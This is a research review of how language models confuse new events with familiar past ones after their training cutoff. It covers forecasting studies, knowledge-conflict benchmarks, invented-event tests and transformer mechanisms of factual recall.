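The researchers asked nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 of the questions became known before the earliest training cutoff among the models, and the answers to the other 276 after the latest. Each model gave a probability *p* that the answer was yes. The researchers graded these forecasts with the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it was no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of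 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, which is hardly better than always answering 50%. To check whether the later questions were simply harder, the researchers looked at the forecasts people had made on Metaculus in the first two weeks of each question. People found the two sets about equally difficult, scoring 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one.

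The timing of the drop in accuracy is even more convincing. GPT-5.1's average error jumped by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff around the end of 2024. On questions from the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but mostly before DeepSeek's, GPT-5.1 had an average error of 0.204 and DeepSeek 0.136. On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. If the questions' dates alone had caused the drop, both models should have got worse at the same time.

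These jumps don't contradict the evidence that cutoffs are blurred. The researchers averaged the scores by quarter, which hides anything that happens over a few weeks, and Metaculus asks about prominent events that a model could learn from little coverage. (They also give DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another.)

The jumps appeared even though the researchers had told the models to use nothing from after January 1, 2023. A model that obeyed would have done equally badly on both sides of its cutoff. Across all nine models, the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily covered events such as elections are harder to suppress. Models are also most likely to mistake new events for these, so asking a model to set its memories aside may work worst in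 the cases where it is most needed.

The models' written reasoning showed little sign of any of this. Almost 99% of the reasoning from models trained specifically to reason didn't mention anything after 2023, yet those models had larger gaps than the others. This is also a reason to be cautious about Gemini's reasoning about simulations, because a model's written reasoning can differ from what determines its answer.

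The study doesn't show models mistaking new events for old ones, because it tested probability forecasts, and a bad forecast about an unknown event isn't a false claim about the past. One example does show a model extrapolating from past events when it lacks information about new ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated a 67% chance that at least one country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. It based this on an estimate that about one country a month had been signing. No country signed that month. Extrapolating like this is sensible in a forecast, but it becomes an error when a user asks what happened and the model reports the usual pattern as fact.

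### Old facts and wrong editions

For years, researchers have tested models on changing facts, mostly in text. In 2022, Kasai and colleagues launched RealTime QA, which tested models each week on questions from news quizzes. They found that GPT-3 tended to give outdated answers when the articles it received didn't contain the right answer. A year later, Vu and colleagues built FreshQA, a set of 600 questions sorted by how quickly their answers change.

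FreshQA also includes questions with a false premise, which a model should reject. ChatGPT seems to have rejected a true premise in the same way in its reply about Maduro. If a test included surprising claims that were false but none that were true, a model could score well by rejecting every surprising claim.

Most tests of this kind can show that a model's facts are old, but fewer can show that it has confused two editions of a recurring event, such as an election or a tournament. If someone asks who holds a title and the model names the previous champion, it may not know about the latest tournament. A test for this confusion has to name the edition in the question and check whether a wrong answer would have been right for an earlier edition. The two editions also need different answers, because if the same champion won both, a model could answer about the wrong tournament and still be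 marked correct.

The tests from 2025 only partly meet these conditions. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) gave models events from Wikipedia's pages about individual years and asked for the dates. The models got the exact year 53% of the time, and the worst answer was off by more than 300 years. Performance fell by at least 27% when they had to give the day. This shows that models often remember an event but not its date, which would make it easier to confuse with a similar one. But the test scored how close the date was and didn't check whether a wrong date belonged to a similar event.

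*Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models for lists with start and end years, such as the positions a politician had held. For one member of the Swedish parliament, a model gave the dates 2006 to 2021 instead of 2014 to 2024. Outdated knowledge could explain the early end date but not the early start. Models also tended to include famous organizations and leave out lesser-known ones, a bias toward the familiar that is unrelated to training cutoffs.

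*Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) ran a third test, which showed the model competing answers. It paired questions, such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014, with Wikipedia pages saved at different times. The page might date from shortly after the year in question or be the latest version, which covers his whole career. If the model names a team from the wrong period, the scorer can tell which two periods it confused. However, playing for a team is a fact that holds for a while, not an event that could be mistaken for another event.

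The clearest example of one edition of an event being confused with another came from a search system. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025), models received Wikipedia pages to help them answer questions about the Olympics. The retrieval step often failed to account for the time given in the question, so some pages described the wrong Games and others described the Olympics in general. If a model then answers with the wrong Games, the error may come from the pages rather than its memory, so an experiment on memory would need to record what the model retrieved as well as what it answered.

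### Invented events from the 2030s

Tests built on real news also go out of date, because the news soon enters the training data of newer models. A question about a change of prime minister in 2022 can't test this in a model from 2026. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using invented future events.

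The ParallelEvents test covers fictional events from 2030 to 2035. The researchers started from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as links between items, and extracted the pattern of facts for a real type of event. A World Cup, for instance, has a host, teams, matches, scores and players. They then had language models fill in the same pattern for a new event, keeping anything already known about it, such as a scheduled venue. People checked the results for contradictions, such as a typhoon whose wind speed didn't match its severity or a tournament bracket that didn't work. They discarded more than a quarter of the events and edited 35% of the people, places and other items in those they kept. The work took about 350 hours.

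The result contains 41 events. Some are new editions of events familiar to every model: the 2034 FIFA World Cup, the 2030 NBA season, the 2035 NFL season and a British general election. Half the World Cup players are real and half are fictional. The election has a close version and a landslide version. Other events are one-off disasters, such as a volcanic eruption that causes a tsunami.

Earlier tests altered real facts, for example by moving the United Kingdom to Oceania. Such changes conflict with other things a model has learned. After these edits, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 18% of related questions correctly. A new World Cup creates no such conflict, because the earlier ones still took place.

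Zheng and colleagues gave three small open models 542 of the new facts by various methods. Placing facts directly in the prompt produced between 54% and 63% correct answers, depending on the model. Simple questions about a single fact went well, at 91%, but questions about an event's consequences reached only 33%, often because the models declined to answer. More elaborate methods that look up linked facts managed 17% and declined 73% of the time. The researchers found that these methods often fetched the wrong facts, and that models sometimes declined even with the right ones. (A model that treats the 2030s as hypothetical might well do that, but the experiment didn't test for it.)

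The best method, Synapse, changed the models' weights by training them on news articles that a stronger model wrote about the invented events, along with questions and pairs of good and bad answers. The bad answers included outdated facts, fabrications and needless refusals. The three trained models answered between 65% and 79% of the questions correctly. They were worse than the prompted models at giving exact numbers, such as a typhoon's wind speed, until their prompts also included ten relevant facts.

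In one example that looks a lot like anchoring, a question asked about the consequences of the 2034 World Cup. The untrained model leaned toward "Neymar", a Brazilian star of earlier tournaments, but the correct answer for the invented event was Endrick, a younger Brazilian. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to outdated knowledge. They scored answers only as right or wrong, so their scores don't distinguish answers borrowed from an earlier World Cup from other mistakes.

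The researchers also wrote 258 questions that a model should decline to answer. Some concerned other events in or after the same years that the model had not been told about, and the rest asked for details too specific for any source to contain. Training on the invented events alone cut the share of these questions that the model declined from 81% to 69% for Llama and from 77% to 63% for OLMo 3, but raised it from 67% to 72% for Gemma 3. Adding general training examples brought Llama's rate above its original level, but OLMo 3 regained only a little of what it had lost. Learning about some new events therefore made two of the three models more likely to answer questions about neighboring events they had never seen.

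## In text tests, when does memory override what the model reads?

In most text experiments on memory and context, the passages contradict a fact the model has already learned, which the invented events of the 2030s do not.

### Altering one fact in a passage

Later researchers have adapted an experiment by Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. It has four steps:

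1. Find a question that the model answers correctly, such as which country the US fought in the First World War (Germany).
2. Take a passage that contains the answer and replace every mention of Germany with another name of the same type, such as Taiwan.
3. Give the model the question and the altered passage.
4. Record whether it answers Germany, Taiwan or something else.

If the model answers Germany, it can't have copied the answer from the passage, so the answer must come from its weights.

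Ideally, the first step would show that the model can answer the question from memory. Longpre and colleagues instead kept the questions that a model answered correctly when given the unaltered passage, which doesn't prove that it could have answered them without the passage. Later tests first ask the question without any passage.

The researchers summarize the results with a memorization ratio, *o* / (*o* + *s*), where *o* is the number of original answers and *s* the number of substitutes. Suppose a model reads 100 altered passages and gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 60 times and some other answer 20 times. Its ratio is 20 / (20 + 60), or 25%. Because the ratio ignores other answers, a model that gave 10 original answers, 30 substitutes and 60 others would also score 25%, although the altered passages confused it far more often. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language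 Models* (2024) points out that the ratio is also uninformative when the model may never have known the original answer. A low score could then reflect missing knowledge rather than a preference for the passage over memory.

Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, a family of language models that they trained further to answer questions from a passage. At best, the models gave the substitute answer in little more than half of cases. A model trained on general questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. Some of the remaining errors may be due to problems with the altered passages, since people found the substitute answer in only 82% of a sample of them, compared with 91% for unaltered passages.

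The model trained on general questions relied on memory much more when the questions were familiar. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set, but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared there. Larger models also relied more on memory. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

The model also relied more on memory when the researchers trained it with poorly matched passages, which makes sense because those passages often didn't contain the answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reported that memory rarely overrode the passages in a model trained to read several of them per question. Its memorization ratio stayed below 3.6% on one set of questions and 8.5% on another. This suggests that the 2021 models relied on memory partly because of how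 the researchers had trained them.

### Coherent passages and implausible claims

Replacing one name can leave a passage that makes little sense. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the US capital and the Washington Monument, the rest of the sentence still suggests Washington. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether models had resisted edited passages because they contradicted memory or only because they were incoherent.

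The researchers asked eight models questions without any passage and had each model write out the background to its answer. A model might answer, for example, that Demis Hassabis was chief scientist of Google DeepMind. ChatGPT then wrote a new passage from scratch in support of a different answer, such as Jeff Dean. The researchers dropped any question where a passage didn't support its answer, or where a model changed its answer after reading its own background text. The model then read the opposing passage and chose among its original answer, the new one and "uncertain".

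The models often kept their original answers when names in a passage had been crudely swapped, as Longpre and colleagues had found, but they mostly adopted the answers given in coherent passages. On questions about people, places and works, GPT-4's memorization ratio was 8.9% and ChatGPT's was 3.7% when both passages contradicted their memory. Many of those passages were false, so the models' tendency to accept new information also made them easy to mislead.

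In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how wrong a document can be before a model rejects it. They asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, first without a document and then with one. Some documents contained the right answer. In others, the researchers multiplied a number by anything from 0.1 to 10, moved a date by up to a century, or replaced a name with a similar, invented or joke name.

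One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It accepted documents that gave 30 or 45 mg. When the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it rejected the implausible number and returned to 20 mg, which was closer to the reference answer but still wrong.

Across the test, models used the document less when its claim was further from their own answer. They also used it less when they were more confident, measured by the probability they gave their own answer. Where this effect was strongest, a rise of ten percentage points in that probability went with a 4.5-point drop in use of the document.

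Most of the errors came from models following the document when it was wrong. When the model's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the six models kept their own answer in only 4–7% of cases. This second situation matches anchoring, where the context is right and memory is out of date. The rate is low, but the effect of confidence suggests it would be higher for a famous look-alike event, which the model would recall with more confidence.

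A model that resists implausible claims will also resist surprising true ones, because implausibility doesn't show whether a claim is false or just new. This may be why ChatGPT denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured.

### Questions from the news

ClashEval's closest test of new events uses 238 questions drawn from Associated Press articles of March 15–25, 2024. GPT-4o answered 8.8% correctly without the article and 97.1% with it. None of the other five models scored above 11% without the article or below 90% with it, so models can use news that was not in their training data.

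But the test made this easy. Each question had a numerical answer and was based on the article the model then received. The question already described the event, so the model never had to work out which event it was reading about.

This kind of scoring can also miss confusion between two editions of an event. One sample question asks how many points the basketball player Paige Bueckers scored in a tournament final "on March 6, 2023", but Bueckers missed that season through injury. GPT-4o, which wrote the questions, probably put the previous year's date on a final played in 2024. A model could still find the right number in the article and score full marks.

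### When the old answer also has support

Web search results seldom all agree, so Xie and colleagues mixed passages that supported a model's memory with passages that contradicted it. The table gives the memorization ratio for each mix.

| Passages supporting the model's memory | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| 1 of 3 | 50.3% | 30.0% |
| 1 of 2 | 65.4% | 43.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 75.4% | 63.3% |
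| 2 of 3 | 91.0% | 86.2% |

Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the jump from 8.9% to 65.4% exaggerates it. A reader with no memory who picked a passage at random would go from 0% to 50%, because one of the two passages now supports the old answer. GPT-4 gives the old answer more often than such a reader would in every mix of passages. ChatGPT does too when two passages support its memory, but not when only one does. So the evidence that the model prefers its memory is good for GPT-4 and mixed for ChatGPT.

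GPT-4's preference was strongest for well-known subjects. With one passage on each side, its ratio reached 80% on questions about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views. This matters for anchoring because look-alike events, such as the Yemeni famine, are well documented.

Passage order affected some models more than passage content did. The smallest Llama 2 model's ratio was 33% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 83% when that passage came last. GPT-4's ratio hardly changed.

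Extra documents can reduce accuracy even if nobody chose them to support the old answer. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to the right one, Claude Opus's score on the news questions fell from 96.6% to 85.3%, and GPT-4o's from 97.1% to 92.4%.

### GPT-5.2 and five smaller models

The models in these tests are now more than two years old. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested five small open models and OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.2. Their study first appeared in June 2025 as *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen*.

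The experiment started with questions that had more than one defensible answer. Each model judged whether each answer was correct, and a question stayed in that model's set only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. This left 7,250 questions for GPT-5.2. The model then read a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, a model might answer that a boulder from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. In a plausible contradiction, the gravity of Mars caused the grooves, and in an implausible one, a dance party did.

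The effect of a contradiction also depended on the task. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible contradictions than on passages that agreed with its memory. When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. Memory and the passage each still influenced the answer when the model was told to disregard that source. Contradictions had little effect when a model only had to copy the sentence containing the answer.

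GPT-5.2 chose from four options, and its score doesn't show which wrong one it picked, so the 31-point drop doesn't mean that it returned to its old answer in 31% of cases. The size of the drop also depends on the passages being absurd, which true news reports seldom are.

Plausibility affected the models differently. When told to use only the passage, Qwen2.5-7B got 47.2% right on plausible contradictions and 42.6% on implausible ones, while Mistral-7B got 28.5% and 38.2%. ClashEval found that models reject claims further from the truth. This probably holds for numbers, where distance is easy to define, but it isn't a general rule about passages.

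Conflicts with memory can also affect scoring when a model grades the test. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether other models' answers matched a reference answer. On 50 examples, two people agreed with each other more often than GPT-4o agreed with them. In one case, the reference answer said only that a toothache is treatable at home. A model repeated dangerous advice from its passage, such as applying motor oil to the tooth, and GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was false. A grader could likewise mark a correct answer about a new event as false if the event happened after the grader's knowledge ends.

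### False facts from before and after the cutoff

A model has memories that can compete with a passage only when the passage covers a period it knows. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) compared passages about known periods with passages about later ones. They trained small open models, mainly Qwen3-8B, on documents about invented facts, with each fact stated in the prompt. They then put false facts that these models had never seen into the prompt and checked whether the models used them as their own knowledge or cited the prompt as the source.

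False facts dated before the cutoff were typically wrong versions of real events, such as the 2012 announcement of the Higgs boson with the wrong mass. One dated after the cutoff was CERN's supposed discovery of a "chrono force" in March 2026.

On questions that required some reasoning from the fact, the models used false facts from before the cutoff as their own knowledge almost as often as models trained directly on those facts. With facts from after the cutoff, they fell short of the directly trained models on every test. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that a model with no prior knowledge of an event attributes the fact to its context.

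The models had less reason to contradict a claim about an unknown period, because they had no memory that conflicted with it, but they also had no related knowledge to connect it to. For a user, "according to the article" is the right way to report something that a model can't confirm. It becomes a problem only if the model goes on to treat the article as fiction, as Gemini did when it reasoned about "simulated" search results.

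The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the date. A "chrono force" is much stranger than a slightly wrong mass, so some of the difference could come from the content of the invented claims. The main tests also used only 25 facts in four categories.

### When events happen in an unusual order

Replacing names doesn't work well for events, because the word for an event is usually a verb. If someone changes "see" to "play" in a sentence about seeing a doctor, the rest of the sentence stops making sense. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*, therefore looked for existing conflicts in two collections of annotated text.

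People usually get sick and then see a doctor. But a text may describe someone who saw a doctor and then became more seriously sick, and a model that relies on the usual order will get this wrong. To find such cases, the researchers calculated how often each order occurs for a given pair of events:

score of an order = passages with that order / all passages with that pair of events

In one collection, for example, "kill before arrest" has a score of 0.69, so killings usually come before arrests. A passage where the arrest comes first goes against this pattern. The researchers counted a passage as a conflict if the score of its order was well below the frequency of that order across all pairs of events.

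They then compared how well models identified the order in ordinary and conflicting passages. RoBERTa-large, a small model they had trained for the task, scored 75.7 out of 100 on the ordinary passages and 59.7 on the conflicting ones. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored 56.8 and 54.7.

So the usual order overrode the text mainly in the model trained on the collection that the researchers used to define that order. GPT-3.5 may have learned a different usual order, and its two-point drop is weak evidence that memory overrode the text. Its score fell much further, from 85.8 to 2.6, on another kind of conflict, in which a text described events in a different order from the one in which they happened. But a model can make that mistake without drawing on any knowledge of the events, by treating the order in which the text mentions them as the order in which they happened.

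This text experiment is the closest one here to anchoring on a past event, because the conflict concerns events and their place in time. However, the expectation is about types of events, such as killings and arrests, whereas a model that anchors identifies a particular earlier event. A general expectation could still contribute, for instance if a model assumes that a monthly pattern has continued, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with the Artemis Accords.

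### A new event leaves the old fact true

In the altered passage about the First World War, Germany and Taiwan are conflicting answers to the same question. When a new event resembles a past one, the answers for each can differ and both be true. For example, police estimated that 60,000 people attended London's "Unite the Kingdom" march in May 2026, and the higher estimate for the September 2025 march can still be right.

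For a model whose training data ends between the two marches, an altered-fact test would change the attendance in a report on the 2025 march to 60,000 and then ask how many people marched in 2025. The model can pass by copying 60,000, the only figure in the report.

A new-event test would use a true report on the 2026 march, so copying from the report would give the right answer to a question about that march but the wrong answer to one about the 2025 march. If the user supplies only a description or photograph of the crowd, there may be no figure or date to copy, and the model must first identify the march. A model could pass the altered-fact test every time and still answer "September 2025" here.

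A model that remembers a march well and rejects a false figure of 60,000 for it would fail the altered-fact test, even though its memory is right. It could still accept a report on a different march. The models in Zheng and colleagues' test had little trouble with simple questions about invented events when the facts were in the prompt.

The memorization ratio doesn't distinguish these cases, because it counts the original answer as wrong whenever it appears. When both events are real, that answer is wrong for the new event but still right for the old one. A text test would therefore have to ask about both events after the model reads the report. A model that always copies from the report would fail the question about the old event, and one that always relies on memory would fail the question about the new one.

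Some of the findings do apply to new events. A strong memory of the earlier event should make it harder for a model to accept the new one, and so should any text that supports the old answer. News reports often contain such text. An article about the May 2026 march could easily mention the September 2025 attendance for comparison. Sun and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kortukov and colleagues that used real documents instead of synthetic ones. Models corrected their answers more reliably than in the synthetic tests, but they were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the document. A truthful article about a new event may therefore make the old answer more likely just by mentioning the earlier event.

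## What inside the model makes the familiar answer win?

A model can read a picture correctly and still name the wrong event. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a crowd, and the model has to choose between an old march it knows from training and a new one it has never seen.

Going by memory alone, the model favors the old march by 50 to 1. The picture fits the new march better: the chance of a picture like this is 0.5 if it shows the old march and 0.9 if it shows the new one. Multiplying the starting odds by those chances (Bayes' rule) gives:

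old : new = 50 × 0.5 : 1 × 0.9 = 25 : 0.9

The old march therefore has a probability of 25/25.9, or about 97%, although the picture itself is evidence for the new one. If the user adds a caption that the model treats as reliable and that favors the new march by 100 to 1, the odds of old to new become 25 to 90. The probability of the old march drops to 25/115, or about 22%.

The 97% comes from the starting odds, which give very little weight to "an event of this kind that I have not seen". If the starting odds were even, the model would give the old march a probability of 36% after seeing the same picture without a caption. If they were 5,000 to 1 in favor of the old march, its probability would be 97% even with the trusted caption, and if the model gave unseen events no weight, no caption could change its answer. Sensible starting odds depend on the date, because a model has missed far more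 marches 18 months after its cutoff than one week after it. People also often ask about pictures because they are in the news, which makes an unseen event more likely.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a similar ratio to describe how a model picks the wrong candidate of two. In their formula, the odds of the wrong answer rise with how common its associations were in the training data relative to those of the right answer. They assume that the details in the prompt don't shift these odds, as if the picture and the caption in the example above were deleted. They expect this assumption to hold when the two candidates rarely appeared together in training, so the model hasn't learned what distinguishes them. A post-cutoff event and its look-alike would be an extreme case, because they can't have appeared together in the training data at all.

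### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to a token's list:

new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head can draw information from different earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time and seems to hold many of the learned facts.

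When a model completes "iPhone was developed by", its early MLPs add related information, including "Apple", to the numbers that represent "iPhone". Attention heads in later layers then carry "Apple" to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. Attention heads can also copy a word there from earlier in the prompt, so a remembered answer can compete with one supplied in the prompt.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) set up that competition in *Competition of Mechanisms* with 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, scored the supplied answer above the remembered one in 96% of them. The researchers also compared the two scores at each of the model's 12 layers, and the supplied answer began to pull ahead after the fifth. The most active attention heads all attended to the word "Google", even those that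 helped "Apple", which they did mostly by lowering the score of "Google". An uncaptioned photograph comes with no supplied name, so the model wouldn't have to suppress one for the old event's name to win.

The 96% overstates how often the prompt beat a memory. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that when the prompt contained no false claim, GPT-2's top answer was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts. The main results held when they kept only the prompts for those 5,179 facts. But when they turned the second sentence into a question, the supplied answer's score fell markedly, so GPT-2 had partly been finishing a repeated sentence. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the attention heads had much less distinct roles.

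Li, Chen and Tong (2025) showed in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that the same head can promote memory in one prompt and context in another. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) had proposed that some heads promote only memory and others only context, which doesn't hold in general. Li and colleagues picked the four heads in Gemma 2B whose removal most strengthened an answer supplied in a single sentence. When a coherent paragraph made the same claim, removing two of the four weakened the answer instead.

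Small changes in wording can also shift the balance between memory and context. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the plain question with a sentence beginning "Of course" changed the share of answers that gave the remembered capital by 95 percentage points. (The abstract puts the largest such change at 80.) So a claim about how much a model relies on its memory means little unless it specifies the wording of the prompt.

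### Two memories, and the date

A model can also hold two conflicting memories. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied this in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave half of the people a second biography with a different university or employer. They trained four small models on all of the biographies, and trained a copy of each without the contradictions.

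In GPT-2 XL, confidence in an answer rose steadily through the middle layers in both copies. From about layer 40 of 48, it kept rising in the clean copy but fell in the other. The other models showed the same pattern, with the conflict appearing in the last few layers. The researchers found no single mechanism that settles such conflicts. They suggest that separate pathways retrieve the two facts and that the one the prompt activates more strongly wins, but they don't consider this proven.

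Replacing the output of one late attention layer with the clean copy's output changed the answer in 21–67% of the invented conflicts, depending on the model, but in only 14–43% of conflicts built from real facts. Real facts have many other connections in the training data, so conflicts built from them are probably harder to trace to one place.

This study examined two facts about one person, not two similar events. An event from the last weeks before a training cutoff might similarly have a weak pathway that competes with an older event's strong one. An event after the cutoff has no pathway in the weights, so only the context can compete with the old answer.

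A date in the prompt can help determine which fact a model recalls. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied three small models and found one or two attention heads in each that mattered for prompts like "In 2004, the president of South Korea was" but not for timeless facts. The heads also responded to dates given indirectly, such as the year of the Athens Olympics.

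Switching these heads off in Llama 2 lowered the average probability of the right answer from 29.7% to 25.6% for facts tied to a year. For timeless facts it barely changed, from 61.8% to 61.7%. The model often gave an answer from another year instead, such as an earlier or later president, which is close to confusing two editions of an event. But the model kept most of its recall, so other parts of it must also connect facts with dates.

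### Old information inside the prompt

Researchers have found a similar bias toward earlier information when a prompt updates the same item several times. Psychologists call this proactive interference, which means that older material makes newer material harder to recall.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, March 2026) compared 39 models on lists in which the values of 46 categories kept changing. For example, "visual art" might be impressionism, then baroque. When each category had three values, the models gave the latest one correctly 94% of the time. With 300 values, they did so only 3% of the time. They did better when asked for the first value, which they still gave correctly 25% of the time with 300 values.

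The models rarely made up a value when they answered wrongly. Chattaraj and Raj classified 9,753 errors that 54 models made on questions about the latest value. In 56.1% of them, the model returned an earlier value from the right category. In another 42.5% it gave no value, and in only 0.2% it gave one that wasn't on the list. Larger models were better at recalling the first value but not reliably better at recalling the latest. OpenAI's o1 ranked first at recalling the first value and 35th at recalling the latest.

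*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, September 2026) looked for the reason inside the models. In one test, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors were old values of the right item. To see whether the model had lost the current value, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers. When Qwen gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8%, compared with only 3–6% for probes with shuffled labels. Qwen's internal state still contained the update, but Qwen didn't use it in its answer.

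Attention accounts for at least part of this. Guo and colleagues compared how much attention went to the old values and to the current one, and found that the old values' share was 19.4 percentage points higher when Qwen got the answer wrong than when it got it right. Several old values can also outweigh the current one together, even when none of them stands out. If four old values and one current value get equal attention, the current one gets only a fifth of the total.

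Repeating an old value near the question made outdated answers much more common. In dialogues about preferences, Qwen gave an old value 75.5–94.5% of the time with the repetition. The repetition could have sounded like a renewed preference, but Qwen still gave an old value 25.5% of the time when the text marked the repetition as historical.

Newer models can fail when the updates are more complicated. Guo and colleagues gave two of them warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's attempts ran out of space. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final state.

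These experiments concern items inside the prompt, so they are only an analogy for events learned in training. Attention compares tokens in the prompt, and an event stored in the weights isn't one of them. The right answer was also always available in the experiments, whereas an uncaptioned photograph of an event after the training cutoff may not give the model the event's name. The findings apply more directly to a long conversation, or a set of search results, that covers both the old event and the new one.

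### Does fame strengthen the pull?

In the odds example, a more heavily covered march would start with better odds. The cleanest evidence for an effect of frequency comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They trained models from scratch on artificial sequences in which one pattern was between 2 and 100 times as common as a similar one. They then measured how often the common pattern's answer appeared in response to the rare pattern, relative to how often the model gave it correctly. This error rate *R* followed the formula

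*R* = α log(*P* / *P*₀)

where *P* is how many times more common the dominant pattern was, and α and *P*₀ are constants. Going from 2 to 10 times as common therefore adds as many errors as going from 10 to 50 times. The formula can't cover a post-cutoff event, because an event that never appears in the training data would make *P* infinite.

Models also made more errors when the detail that distinguished the two patterns was short compared with the text they shared. In one example, a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea answered "Kim Jong Un", as if the question didn't include the word "singer". Similarly, two marches on the same street with the same flags might differ only in a few small details. Larger models made more of these errors, which fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that larger models relied more on memory.

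Results with real facts are less consistent. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models answered from memory, instead of following the false statement, more often when the country was frequently mentioned. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such effect. Perhaps those models had seen so much text that they knew even the rarer countries well. The researchers also had to estimate frequency from general text, because Qwen's training data isn't public.

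*Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that 40–70% of the wrong answers it examined named something more popular than the right answer. This doesn't establish that models favor popular answers, because wrong answers chosen without regard to popularity might produce a similar figure. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted Llama 3 8B's answers by the subject's Wikipedia page views. For the most viewed subjects, 14% of answers were errors based on a real association with the subject, compared with 1% for the least viewed. Correct answers were also more common for the most viewed subjects, at 52% compared with 5%, so the model knew more about popular subjects and had more opportunities to misapply that knowledge.

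Hu and colleagues found evidence that models don't simply pick the more famous name. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists, added a fact to each that ruled one out, and had models choose between them. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort chose wrongly in 8.2% of cases when the wrong scientist was the more famous one and in 13.5% of the other cases. The other models showed the same pattern. A likely reason is that a model has learned more about a famous person, including facts that rule that person out.

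The same could apply to events. A model that knows the portrait of Amal Hussain well should be more likely to think of it when shown a starving child, but also better able to notice that the child in Gaza is someone else. To notice this, though, it has to use what it knows. In 61% of the cases where Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort chose the wrong scientist, it could answer separate questions about the deciding fact for both scientists. When Hu and colleagues put both biographies in the prompt, six of the eight model configurations made no errors.

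A shocking event might influence a model more than its number of reports suggests, although no one has tested this with news events. But *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment, in which models were trained on single odd texts, such as one linking joy with the color vermilion. One model then also suggested vermilion as the color of polluted water. The lower the probability a model gave the key word before training, the more the word spread to other answers.

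### Strong memory, no place for the new, or a trained guess

The most obvious explanation for anchoring is that the model's memory of the old event is too strong, which in the odds example means the 50 is too large. Another possibility is that the model has no adequate category for unseen events, which means the 1 is too small. We can't tell which is true from the answer alone, because 50 to 1 and 1 to 0.02 are the same odds.

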